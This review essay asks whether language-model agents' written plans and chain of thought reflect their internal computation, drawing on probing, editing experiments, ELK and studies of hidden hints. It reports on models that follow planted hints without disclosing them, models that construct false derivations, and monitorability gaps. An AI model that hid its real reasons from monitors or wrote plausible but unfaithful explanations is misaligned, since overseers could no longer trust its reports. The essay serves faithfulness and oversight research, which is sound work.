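# Do the Written States and Plans of Language-Model Agents Reflect What the Models Compute?

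## What it means for an agent's words to match its computation

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It becomes an agent when some of its output is treated as actions, such as commands to a household robot, clicks in a web shop or moves in a game. A *language-model planner* is a model that chooses actions towards a goal, usually after writing about the situation and the next steps. Its *textual state* is its written description of the current situation, for example that it is at the kitchen counter with empty hands. Its plan consists of *plan labels*, which are words or phrases that name a subgoal, step or action, such as "find the tomato".

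Readers naturally take these words as an account of why the agent acts as it does, but the model computes by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. The patterns in those numbers that drive the agent's choice might carry the same meanings as the words, or they might represent the situation in a quite different way that the words don't capture. Anyone who monitors an agent by reading its plans assumes that the meanings match. Experiments can test that assumption, but only once it is clear what would count as a match between a word and a pattern of numbers.

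### The planning loop

At each step, the environment sends an observation, the model writes some reasoning and an action, and the environment carries out the action. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which software appends all of this to one growing text and passes the whole text back to the model at every step. At step *t*, the model chooses its action from the history (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action, along with the reasoning it has written so far.

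Some designs make the model write out the state. *StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024) has it write its goal, location, inventory and a thought before every action. *LLM-State* (Chen, Xiao and Hsu, 2023) divides the work between separate calls to a model: one picks out the relevant objects, another writes down their attributes and a summary of what has happened, and another chooses actions from that description. The description can contain facts that no sensor reported, as when the robot heats milk in the microwave and the model infers that the milk is hot and writes it down. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a second model write out several imagined future steps, which the agent reads before it takes a real one.

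Each step contains a smaller loop. The model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each run of the model produces one new token. Software adds that token to the text and runs the model again. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) writes this as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where Sₖ is the text so far, M is the model and ⊕ means appending. The paper compares the model to a person working on a problem at a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word to the board in each interval. Anything the person needs after a reset must be on the board. Real systems cache some intermediate numbers to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the tokens. The reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action is called its *chain of thought*.

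### Activations, features, probes, interventions

In a single run, the model passes the tokens through a stack of *layers*. At each layer and token position, it holds an *activation*, a vector of numbers that the next layer takes as input and updates. The last layer produces probabilities for the next token. A *feature* is a property encoded in activations that later computation can use, for example that the agent is at the second container or that a certain object still has to be moved.

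To look for a feature, researchers collect many activations, label each with the true value of the property, and train a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict the property from the activation. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activations contain the information, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. *Use and usability* (2026), which covers both brains and machines, points out that a pattern in one brain area that never reaches any other area has no role in producing behaviour, however easily an experimenter can decode it. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers need an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the text or the activations to see whether the action changes.

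*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns this into three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. The last criterion is useful because errors can help show what a pattern represents. If a model's "letter is here" pattern fires when there is no letter, and the model then behaves as though there were one, that is good evidence that the pattern means what its label suggests.

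### The container task

A small planning task from *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) is simple enough to serve as the example throughout this discussion. Five containers stand in a row. From left to right, Bucket A holds a car and a key, Basket A a creature and a letter, Basket B a beer, Crate A a coat, and Basket C a crown. The goal is for Bucket A to hold only the car, Basket A only the creature, Basket B nothing, Crate A the beer and the coat, and Basket C the crown. The agent must end up holding any object the goal leaves out, which here means the key and the letter. It can move left or right by one container, grab an object from the container where it stands, or put one down there. It can hold several objects at once.

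The agent started at Basket B and has moved left once, so it now stands at Basket A, the second container. The next correct act is to grab the letter. (Fetching the key first would take just as many operations, since the agent passes Basket A again on its way right, but Li and colleagues label the letter as the next object.)

Their models output only actions. A planner in the *StateAct* manner might write something like this first:

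- Goal: car in Bucket A, creature in Basket A, Basket B empty, beer and coat in Crate A, crown in Basket C, key and letter in hand
- Location: Basket A
- Holding: nothing
- Here: creature, letter
- Plan: the letter is the nearest object to collect, so pick it up; then get the key from Bucket A; then carry the beer to Crate A
- Action: grab letter

Every line is correct and the action is right. None of that settles what happened inside the model.

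### Match, use and completeness

An agent's words can be checked against its computation with three tests. They pass the *match* test if some internal feature has the meaning of the written word, the *use* test if that feature helps cause the action, and the *completeness* test if the text leaves out nothing important to the action. A planner can complete an action, such as grabbing a letter, and still fail any one of these tests.

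Match can fail even when the feature behind a word drives the action and the text omits no other cause. In the task prompt, the contents read "a car, a key" for Bucket A, "a creature, a letter" for Basket A and "a beer" for Basket B. In every container from which the agent must take something, the object to take is listed last. Suppose the feature behind the word "letter" in the plan encodes *last item listed here*, and has nothing to do with what the goal leaves over. The feature makes the agent take the letter, but it doesn't mean what the word means. If the experimenter listed the letter before the creature, the agent would take the creature. Strictly speaking, a failed match leaves no feature for the use test to examine, so it makes sense to test whatever feature goes with the word. Similarly, completeness requires only that each cause have some counterpart in the text, and the match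 test covers whether that counterpart has the right meaning.

Now suppose that every word has its feature, including "nearest". The model computes how far away each object is, and a probe can read the distances. But when a researcher erases the distance feature, the agent still grabs the letter, because the choice depends on two other facts in the text, that the agent is at Basket A and that the letter has to end up in hand. The word "nearest" therefore passes match but fails use, because the model computed the distances but didn't use them to choose the letter.

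A plan can be accurate but incomplete. Suppose that the features for location, distance and the missing letter all exist and all contribute. The prompt also contains two worked examples, and in both of them a grab follows the first move. That pattern leads the model to take the letter now rather than go for the key, which would have been just as short. The plan doesn't mention the examples, so a reader who relied on it would mispredict the agent if someone changed them.

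Completeness is the hardest of these to establish, because it requires ruling out every influence on the action that the text doesn't mention, and no experiment can do that easily. To show that a text is incomplete, a researcher only needs to add one influence to the prompt and find that it changes the action but doesn't appear in the text.

The research literature mostly uses one word, *faithfulness*, for all of this. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from *plausibility*. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one reflects how the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because the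 judge would trust it without good reason. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts their view that faithfulness comes in degrees, and adds that a check counts only if it could have refuted the explanation. Checking that the plan above is sensible gives no evidence about the model, because any competent person who read the puzzle would write the same plan without access to the model.

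Tests of faithfulness also have no ground truth to be checked against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe the decision process itself, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. A researcher can record every activation in an open model, but the recording doesn't show which ones mattered or what they represented.

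### True of the world, false of the model

The textual state describes containers and objects, but the question here is whether it matches the model's activations. It can be right about the objects without matching the activations, or wrong about them and still match. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that distinguishes an accurate description of how a model decides from a correct argument for the answer. A model can reach the right answer by a method that the correct argument doesn't mention. In the container task, for example, it can do so with the last-item rule, and all six lines of the textual state are still true.

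Many agent papers report how accurately an agent's written state describes its environment. Rozanov and Rei tracked the real state of a simulated household from the actions that the environment accepted, and found that their agent's written state agreed with it 88% of the time. This result is useful for judging whether the agent keeps track of the facts, but it doesn't show whether the agent uses what it writes, because a planner that wrote an accurate location line and then ignored it could score just as well.

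An agent's text can be false about the world and still describe the model accurately. Suppose the agent stands at Basket A but writes "Location: Basket B" and tries to grab the beer. If the model's internal location feature also encodes Basket B, and that feature produced the attempt, then the line describes the model well. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a neural network with the same kind of fault. Part of the network treats two different inputs as the same, and this internal mistake helps to explain why it outputs the wrong label. Mistakes are therefore often more informative than successes, because a researcher can check whether the features share the text's particular error. When the agent is right, the text and the features may both match the true state of the world for unrelated reasons.

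### What the text does

Besides having a meaning, an agent's text can relate to its computation in different ways. It can report a computation that has already finished. By the time the model finishes reading the prompt, its activations may already encode the choice to grab the letter, and the plan then states that choice. Text can also be working memory. The model may need several tokens to work out which objects the goal leaves over, but once it has written "key and letter in hand", later runs can read the answer instead of working it out again. Text can also have no effect on the action, in which case an experimenter could change "letter" to "crown" in the plan and the agent would still grab the letter.

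These roles overlap. A report can be accurate and have no effect, and a line that does nothing now may matter five steps later, when the agent turns right and has to remember the beer. Levy and colleagues stress how different a memory is from a report. Unlike a log of what happened, a state holds only what the next step needs, and many different computations could have produced the same state. Chittepu and colleagues provide an unusually pure example of memory. In their agents, a fixed Python program, which a search procedure found beforehand, updates a short state after every observation and discards the raw history. The model depends on that text for everything it knows about the past, but the text cannot be a report of the model's computation because the model did not write it.

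If editing the text changes the agent's action, later computation depends on the text. But it may not use the words in their ordinary sense. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes a number sequence (the Catalan numbers) step by step from its own earlier outputs. The ordinary version writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Another version adds ten to every number it writes and subtracts ten from every number it reads, so it writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The second version works equally well, and any edit to its numbers would disrupt it, but someone who took those numbers at face value would be wrong about every one.

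### Two versions of the surface claim

We divide the agent's situation into letters, baskets and subgoals. The idea that this human ontology is only a surface description of the model's computation has a weaker and a stronger version, and the two need different evidence.

In the strong form of mismatch, the model has no features that correspond to its words. It would have learned to produce "Letter", "Basket A" and "collect the key" in the right places, and perhaps to read them back as a private code, while computing with properties that people have no words for. Levy and colleagues come closest to this view. They suggest that a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might encode something else, and they expect real encodings to be far more intricate than adding ten. They show that this could happen, but they also take seriously the possibility that a model that has learned from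 so much human language may have a built-in tendency to use words in line with their meanings.

In the weak form, the features exist but don't determine the action, so there is match without use. For example, the model would encode that the letter has to be collected, and a probe would find this, but something else, such as the last-item rule, would determine which object the model picks.

*From Tokens to States* (2026) could be mistaken for a surface claim because it holds that a language model's picture of the world lies in its activations and that the tokens are only an interface. But the activations it describes encode things people recognise, such as the position on a game board, so if anything it counts against the strong form. A missing feature for one word also proves little. To choose its next act, the agent in the container task needs the information that the letter is here and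 has to be collected, but not the coat or the crown. A planner that drops those two from its activations may only be using a *state abstraction*, a description that merges situations whose differences don't matter for the task.

Finding the feature that corresponds to a word with a well-controlled probe refutes the strong form for that word, but not the weak form. To refute the weak form, a researcher has to change the feature and see the action change accordingly. Each claim can be true of some words in a plan and false of others, so a result for "location" can't be assumed to hold for "subgoal".

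## Theoretical reasons for words and features to agree or differ

The container agent's written state covers seven objects and five containers, but the agent used it only to pick up a letter. A planner could perform perfectly with far less information. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, has different definitions of how much information a planner needs, and Li and colleagues designed the container task so that the amount differs under each definition.

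### Three levels of state abstraction

Let *s* be a complete state of the task (here, the current arrangement and the goal), *a* an action, T(s′|s, a) the probability that *a* leads from *s* to s′, and R(s, a) the reward. A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state *s* to a merged state φ(s). Abstractions differ in the condition two states must meet to be merged.

The most detailed one preserves the world's dynamics and rewards. It may merge s₁ and s₂ only if, for every action *a* and every merged state *x*,

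R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Σ T(s′|s₁, a) = Σ T(s′|s₂, a),

where both sums run over all the states s′ that φ assigns to *x*. Actions in the container task have certain results, so the condition is simpler there: the same action must earn the same reward from both states and lead both to the same merged state. The names of the containers can go, because the agent acts on whichever container it stands at, and calling Bucket A something else changes no move and no reward. Everything else has to stay. An abstraction that lost the crown couldn't predict what the agent would be able to grab at the far right.

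A coarser abstraction preserves only the value of each action. Q*(s, a) is the most total reward the agent can expect if it takes *a* now and acts as well as possible afterwards, and two states may merge if

Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action *a*.

Li and colleagues give a reward of −*r* for a legal action, −(*r* + *r′*) for an illegal one, and +*r* for the action that completes the goal. From Basket A, the shortest solution takes eight actions: grab the letter, go left, grab the key, go right twice, grab the beer, go right, put the beer down. Without discounting, grabbing the letter has a value of −7*r* + *r* = −6*r*. Going right first adds two moves and has a value of −8*r*. Trying to grab the beer is illegal, changes nothing, and has a value of −7*r* − *r′*. None of these values depends on which object is in which of the two rightmost containers. Swapping the coat and the crown in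 both the current arrangement and the goal would leave every value the same.

The coarsest abstraction preserves only the best action, π*(s). Two states may merge whenever

π*(s₁) = π*(s₂).

Now the agent needs the next object to handle and where that object is. If it's in the container here, grab it. If it's in the agent's hand, put it down. If it's to the left or right, move that way. (Going left for the key first is also worth −6r, so π* here rests on the tie-break in favour of the letter.)

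| What the abstraction preserves | Name in Li and colleagues | What it keeps at Basket A |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics and rewards | World-irrelevant | Contents of all five positions, objects in hand, the agent's position, and the full goal |
| Value of every action | Q*-irrelevant | Position 2; nothing in hand; creature and letter here; containers to visit, counted from here: 0, −1, +1, +2; next object: letter |
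| Best action | π*-irrelevant | Next object: letter; where it is: here |

The names are confusing. "Q*-irrelevant" means that whatever the abstraction drops is irrelevant to Q*.

The definition requires even less than the two variables in the bottom row. A single value, the best action ("grab letter"), satisfies it. Any model that has settled on the right action trivially holds this abstraction, so finding it in the activations provides little evidence about whether the model represents a world of baskets and letters.

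### What a planner can do without

A competent planner therefore need not represent internally what its text says. The prompt stays available at every step, so the model can return to it, work out the next object again and discard the rest. Two variables are enough at the moment of choice, and the other lines of the text need no counterpart in the activation that produces the action. The definitions establish only what a planner can discard. Probes can test what actual models discard, and those used by Li and colleagues mostly found the coarser abstractions.

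The permission also concerns how much the features cover more than what kind of features they are. "Letter" and "here" are ordinary concepts, and a model that held only those would fail the match test for some words while using the rest in their normal sense. A similar pattern appears when a search procedure chooses what an agent may remember. The programs that Chittepu and colleagues obtained for a household task keep the agent's location, the places it has searched, where the target is, what it holds and the phase of the task, a list a person might also have picked. For a science task that involves classifying things, the program instead keeps a small model of the entities and their locations, so the right amount of detail depends on the task. These memories are texts outside the model, so they show only that a sufficient state *can* be short and readable.

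A planner's picture of the world may also be wrong in ways its task never exposes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained models on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. The models proposed a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two intersections. Their activations also appeared to encode the current location. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' outputs, it contained nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. The models' performance also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

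Valid next steps are weak evidence of a correct state. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move from more than 99% of positions and encodes nothing about the board. Their own tests compare longer continuations, checking whether a model allows the same onward journeys after two routes to the same intersection and different ones after routes to different intersections. The taxi models didn't describe their state in words, so the result isn't direct evidence about whether words match computation. But it does mean that we can't infer from an agent's good plans that it has the state it describes.

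Varied questions, however, push a model to represent more of what a text describes. Li and colleagues contrast a reader who records where each object is with one who records only how many objects each box holds. The counts are enough for questions about counts but useless for working out what happens if the key moves to Box C. A general-purpose language model faces questions of every sort, while a model fine-tuned on one planning task faces only one sort, so there is more reason to expect features for all of the text's contents in the general model.

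### Human text and shared abstractions

The most direct reason to expect words and features to agree is that language models learn from human writing. To predict how a story about a letter in a basket continues, it helps to keep track of the letter and the basket. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from most of the large AI developers, makes the related claim that pretraining gives models a strong "natural language prior", so they tend to use words in their reasoning much as people do. The paper presents this as how current models behave and doesn't claim that it must hold.

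A model that predicts human writing needs features for letters and baskets, but it also needs to predict what a person would say about a puzzle containing them. This second skill is enough for it to write "the letter is the nearest object to collect", regardless of why it chose the letter. Pretraining therefore gives good reason to expect that common words match features in the model, but much weaker reason to expect that the model uses those features to choose its actions.

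Words and features might also agree because different learners arrive at the same concepts, even without learning from human text. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, distant parts of the world affect one another only through a limited amount of summary information, so very different learners will find the same high-level concepts useful. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024, neural networks' representations converge on a shared model of the reality behind their data as the networks become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. If either hypothesis is right, a planner would have something like our concept of a container because that concept is useful for representing the task.

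*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a formal condition for such a correspondence, under the name "ontology translation".

The vector λ̂ lists how strongly each of the model's features is present in a situation, and λ does the same for a person's features. The condition is that some linear map Ψ satisfies Ψ∘λ̂ = λ, which makes each human feature a fixed weighted sum of the model's features. The two sets of features can still look very different. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a person who thinks of a diamond as in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, and a model that stores what is at every point in space. A simple procedure that checks each point recovers the person's description from the model's.

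The evidence for convergence is easy to overrate. *From Tokens to States* relies on a model that saw only the moves of the board game Othello, yet whose activations encode the whole board with over 99% accuracy. But Li and colleagues point out that the set of legal moves in Othello reveals most of the board, so even the coarsest useful abstraction is almost the full state. The model may have learned the board because nothing simpler was enough for its task. The taxi models could rely on a simpler representation, and they didn't learn the map. Defenders of convergence can fairly reply that more capable models with more varied training would learn it, but this is still a prediction.

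### Reasoning too long for one pass

The necessity argument rests on how information moves through a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. Information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but it can get from a late layer back to an early one only when the model writes a token and reads it again. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must pass through the written text at some point. Scott Emmons and colleagues, also in 2025, applied this to monitoring. They argued that a chain of thought may rationalise a decision already made if the model can reach its answer in one pass, but if it can't, the text is part of the computation and the reasoning has to appear there.

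Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated on eleven models from six families the test that Emmons and colleagues had run on Google's Gemini models. They gave each model 60 hard science questions that it could normally answer and planted a hint towards a wrong option. A simple hint stated the option in the data around the question. A complex hint gave a rule that the model had to use to work out the option. They counted how often a model switched to the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points to 38, with GPT-5.5 the highest. For complex hints, it was close to zero in most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but it almost always acknowledged them.

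The argument predicts this result, but Dhoot and colleagues note that it has two possible explanations. A model may ignore a complex hint because it can't decode it without written reasoning, or because it's less likely to act on a hint once it has to spell it out. The experiment can't separate these. Most of the models tested also needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 barely did, so a guarantee based on what a model can't do in one pass has to be checked again for each new model.

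The guarantee may not apply to the container task. After fine-tuning, Li and colleagues' action-only models reached the goal in 88% (Llama 2 13B) and 92% (Mistral 7B) of the puzzles, so any plan such a model wrote first would be optional. Before fine-tuning, the same models solved only about 3% and 2%, so written steps might matter more for a weaker planner.

Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning can leave out something important. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, using a medical task in which a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chose among ten thyroid diagnoses from a patient's details. To ensure that the reasoning was necessary, they kept only cases in which the model, forced to answer at once, gave the right diagnosis with a probability below 1%. They then sampled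 the reasoning many times with and without one detail in the prompt. If the model is right with probability p₁ when the detail is present and p₀ when it's absent, then under their assumptions the detail must have influenced at least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the correct answers. This lower bound averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a field labelled "query on thyroxine", yet the reasoning almost never included either as a factor.

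The patient's sex and the thyroxine field influenced the model's answers mostly through the writing of the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention them. Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model instead added such a detail silently at the end. They took reasoning the model had written without seeing the detail, held it fixed, inserted the detail into the prompt and made the model answer. This reproduced only about 7% of the effect of sex and 14% of the effect of the thyroxine field. They suggest that a detail can slightly bias many steps that are mainly about something else, and they expect text to become reliable only when a factor needs a long run of steps devoted to it. Their models had at most 31 billion parameters. The method also gives rates over many responses, so it can't identify which particular diagnoses the patient's sex affected.

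The necessity argument has another gap, which matters more for the meaning of plan labels. It shows that the text carries information the model needs, but not how the text encodes that information. The number-sequence program that adds ten to everything it writes also needs its text. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could use tokens with meanings completely different from their usual ones, and they cite the natural language prior to explain why current models mostly don't. So the claim that necessary text is readable depends on the pretraining argument, with all its weaknesses, and would fail for a model that had learned to write in code.

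### Rewards for approved text

Ordinary training does not reward a model for describing its own computation accurately, whether it scores the reasoning or only the final result. Korbak and colleagues note that when people or reward models judge the reasoning, it comes under pressure to look helpful and harmless, whereas when training rewards only the final result, the reasoning can take any form that leads to that result. The second situation is better for monitoring because the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look good.

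Dhoot and colleagues looked for such effects in OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish versions from successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, it followed planted hints most often and was most open about doing so. It often worked out the correct answer and then described giving in to the hint. After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, it followed hints less often, but when it did follow one, it tended to construct a derivation of the hinted answer and present it as its own. Reinforcement learning on checkable results didn't undo this. The study covered only one model family and 100 questions, so it is more useful as an example of the problem than as an estimate of its extent.

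In the same paper, however, Dhoot and colleagues used complex hints that some models could decode in one pass, and those models mostly wrote out the decoding anyway. The rate of following a hint without acknowledging it never exceeded 30% for any model and type of hint. Models seem to write out their reasoning far more than they need to, though further training could remove a habit that they learned in training.

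### Translators and simulators

Christiano and colleagues worked out what happens when developers do try to reward accurate reports. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a given series of actions. If a robber is going to put a picture in front of the lens, the predictor has to represent that somehow to forecast the video correctly. The developers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on easy cases in which people can tell what happened.

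Two different reporters do perfectly on those cases. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal variables into human terms. A *human simulator* uses the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe, and outputs that. In the easy cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same training loss. When the tampering is too clever for a person to notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

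If the people who label the data make mistakes, the simulator does better in training than the translator because it reproduces those mistakes. A preference for simple solutions does not reliably favor the translator either. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which assesses proposals from a public contest, considers cases in which simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. One proposal was to reward answers that depend on the predictor's internal state, but a simulator can satisfy that by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a person would find possible.

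This problem is harder for plans. Christiano and colleagues chose to consider only facts about the outside world, which a person can judge correctly at least in easy cases. When a container agent explains why it took the letter, the grader has no easy cases, because nobody can see the reason by looking at the baskets. Suppose the agent chose the letter because of the last-item rule. The translator would answer "It was listed last", and a grader would probably mark that down as a silly reason. The simulator would answer "It was the nearest object to collect", which would get full marks because it is what a person would believe. The grader's errors in such cases would consistently favour the simulator.

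*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. An agent that predicts how its evaluators will judge an answer can be just as capable as an honest one, and such a strategy can't distinguish the two. In the paper's example, an AI answers questions about weather reports that contain temperature, rainfall and wind. Developers can check answers about these measurements, but nobody measured the sunshine, so no reward can depend directly on whether the sun shone. The proof assumes that the agent and its questioners use the same variables with the same names, so even complete convergence on human concepts wouldn't guarantee honest reports.

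However, training may still produce an honest reporter even if nothing guarantees it. Christiano and colleagues look for any conceivable case in which a training method fails, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. The vault example also differs from a working agent because the reporter's answers never feed back into the predictor, so a false answer doesn't hurt the predictor's performance. An agent that relies on its own notes can fail because of a false one. For example, if it writes that it already has the key and later acts on that note, it leaves the key behind. When text serves as memory, success at the task therefore favours notes that later steps can use. This pressure applies to notes about location and inventory, but hardly at all to the stated reason for taking the letter, which no later step needs to read.

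## Experiments that edit the written reasoning, state or plan

The simplest way to test whether an agent depends on its text is to change the text and keep everything else the same. In the container task, the agent stands at Basket A and plans to pick up the letter. A researcher can replace "letter" with "creature" in the plan, give the altered text back to the model and let it choose an action. If the agent now picks up the creature, the plan helped to cause the choice. If it still picks up the letter, the choice came from something else, such as the goal, which is still in the prompt.

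The model chooses an action *a* given a situation *x* and a text *c*. The experiment compares P(a | x, c) with P(a | x, c′), where c′ is the edited text. The edit can delete the text, cut it short, replace it with filler or change its meaning. A good experiment also tries a paraphrase, because new wording alone can affect the model slightly. All of these edits test whether the model uses the text. To test whether the text is complete, researchers add an influence to the prompt and leave the text unedited.

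### Hidden biases and corrupted reasoning

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an influential test of completeness by putting biases into prompts. For example, they arranged the correct answers in the worked examples in a positional pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these biases systematically changed the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them.

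In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter assistant model. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections, usually after three to six sentences of reasoning. In one test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. In another, they had a second model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, and the assistant continued from there.

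The written reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three collections of science questions. The assistant could answer 96% of the easiest science questions correctly without any reasoning, so reasoning could do little to improve its accuracy there. That doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because answers can depend on reasoning that barely improves accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other set except algebra.

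In one of their examples, the question is what share of the fictional Huhulians own at least four televisions, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, and the model then calculated 6%. It found no such option and chose 4.67%. The calculation followed from the ordinary meaning of the altered number, so the example, unlike a summary percentage, gives some evidence of how the model read the text as well as whether it used it.

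Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which didn't improve accuracy over answering directly, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from the extra computation that more tokens allow. When they repeated some of the tests on models of different sizes, the larger models usually depended less on what they had written. None of these models had the long reinforcement learning on reasoning that many newer models have had, so the exact figures may not apply to those newer models.

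### Hints that change the answer

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test of completeness to such reasoning models. They planted hints in the questions, as Dhoot and colleagues later did. Among answers that switched to the hinted option, they measured how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint (the disclosure rate). Young reports rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

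Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The hints included a professor's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, the answer an automatic grader expected, and an answer from a stolen answer key. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times and disclosed the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size. The models disclosed the stolen key 79.4% of the time, but the supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

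The rates also depend heavily on how researchers measure disclosure. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double the earlier one. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. The two figures for this one model differ by more than the figures for almost any two models in Young's study. A second scoring method, which accepted certain keywords as disclosure, raised the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. A model can easily mention a professor without admitting that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

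The results also depend on which text a monitor reads. In a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of the switched answers, but the final response to the user mentioned it in only 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint internally and suppress it in their answers. But the model also wrote the reasoning, so the count compares two kinds of output and doesn't measure the model's internal computation.

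The same model discloses some influences more often than others. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate ranged from zero to 59% across seven cues, while the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lacked R1's kind of reasoning training, never exceeded 7%. More recent models still have this problem. In the tests by Dhoot and colleagues, GPT-5.5 was the model that most often followed simple hints without mentioning them.

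If a planner doesn't disclose a hint it used, that shows only that its written reasoning is incomplete. A model might work through some chemistry and choose option C without mentioning a professor's hint, but the chemistry may still have helped determine the answer. To find out, researchers have to edit the written chemistry and see whether the answer changes.

### Driving models trained with and without reasoning

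Driving models are useful for these experiments because they output a trajectory, a series of points the car should pass through. A small influence can shift the trajectory by a few centimetres, even when it might be too weak to change a multiple-choice answer. Many of these systems are *vision-language-action models*, which take in images and text and produce actions, often after writing an explanation.

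Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, assembled about 50,000 examples from recordings of human driving. For each one, GPT-4.1 was given the facts of the scene and the path the driver then took, and wrote reasoning to explain that path. The models therefore learned to imitate explanations that another system had written after the fact.

The researchers then trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, each missing different inputs or outputs, and scored the driving over three seconds. The open-loop score compares a plan with the recorded driving, while the closed-loop score comes from a simulation in which the car follows the model's plans.

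| Version of the model | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs, with reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| All inputs, no reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No images, no reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| With reasoning, no movement history | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| With reasoning, no history or current vehicle state | 57.70 | 81.32 |
| With reasoning, no history, vehicle state or navigation | 54.56 | 79.19 |

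Removing the reasoning made almost no difference to these measures of driving, and neither did removing the camera images as well. This is presumably because a car's position in three seconds is easy to extrapolate from its recent movement. Extra training with rewards for accurate planning didn't change this result. Song and colleagues concluded that the reasoning was a by-product of training rather than a cause of the plan.

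Their analysis of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens, supports this less well than they suggest. In the final layer, 27% of the trajectory tokens' attention went to the vehicle and navigation text, 19% to the reasoning and less than 2% to the images. But 19% is not negligible, and in the earlier layers they examined, the reasoning received more attention than the vehicle and navigation text. Attention also doesn't show how the model uses the information.

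In another test, Song and colleagues mirrored the car's recorded movement without changing the images, so that a past drift to the left became one to the right. This reversed the planned manoeuvre. In every output they inspected from one model, the reasoning still supported the correct direction while the trajectory went the other way, so the direction given in the reasoning didn't determine which way the car would turn.

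### Driving models with edited reasoning

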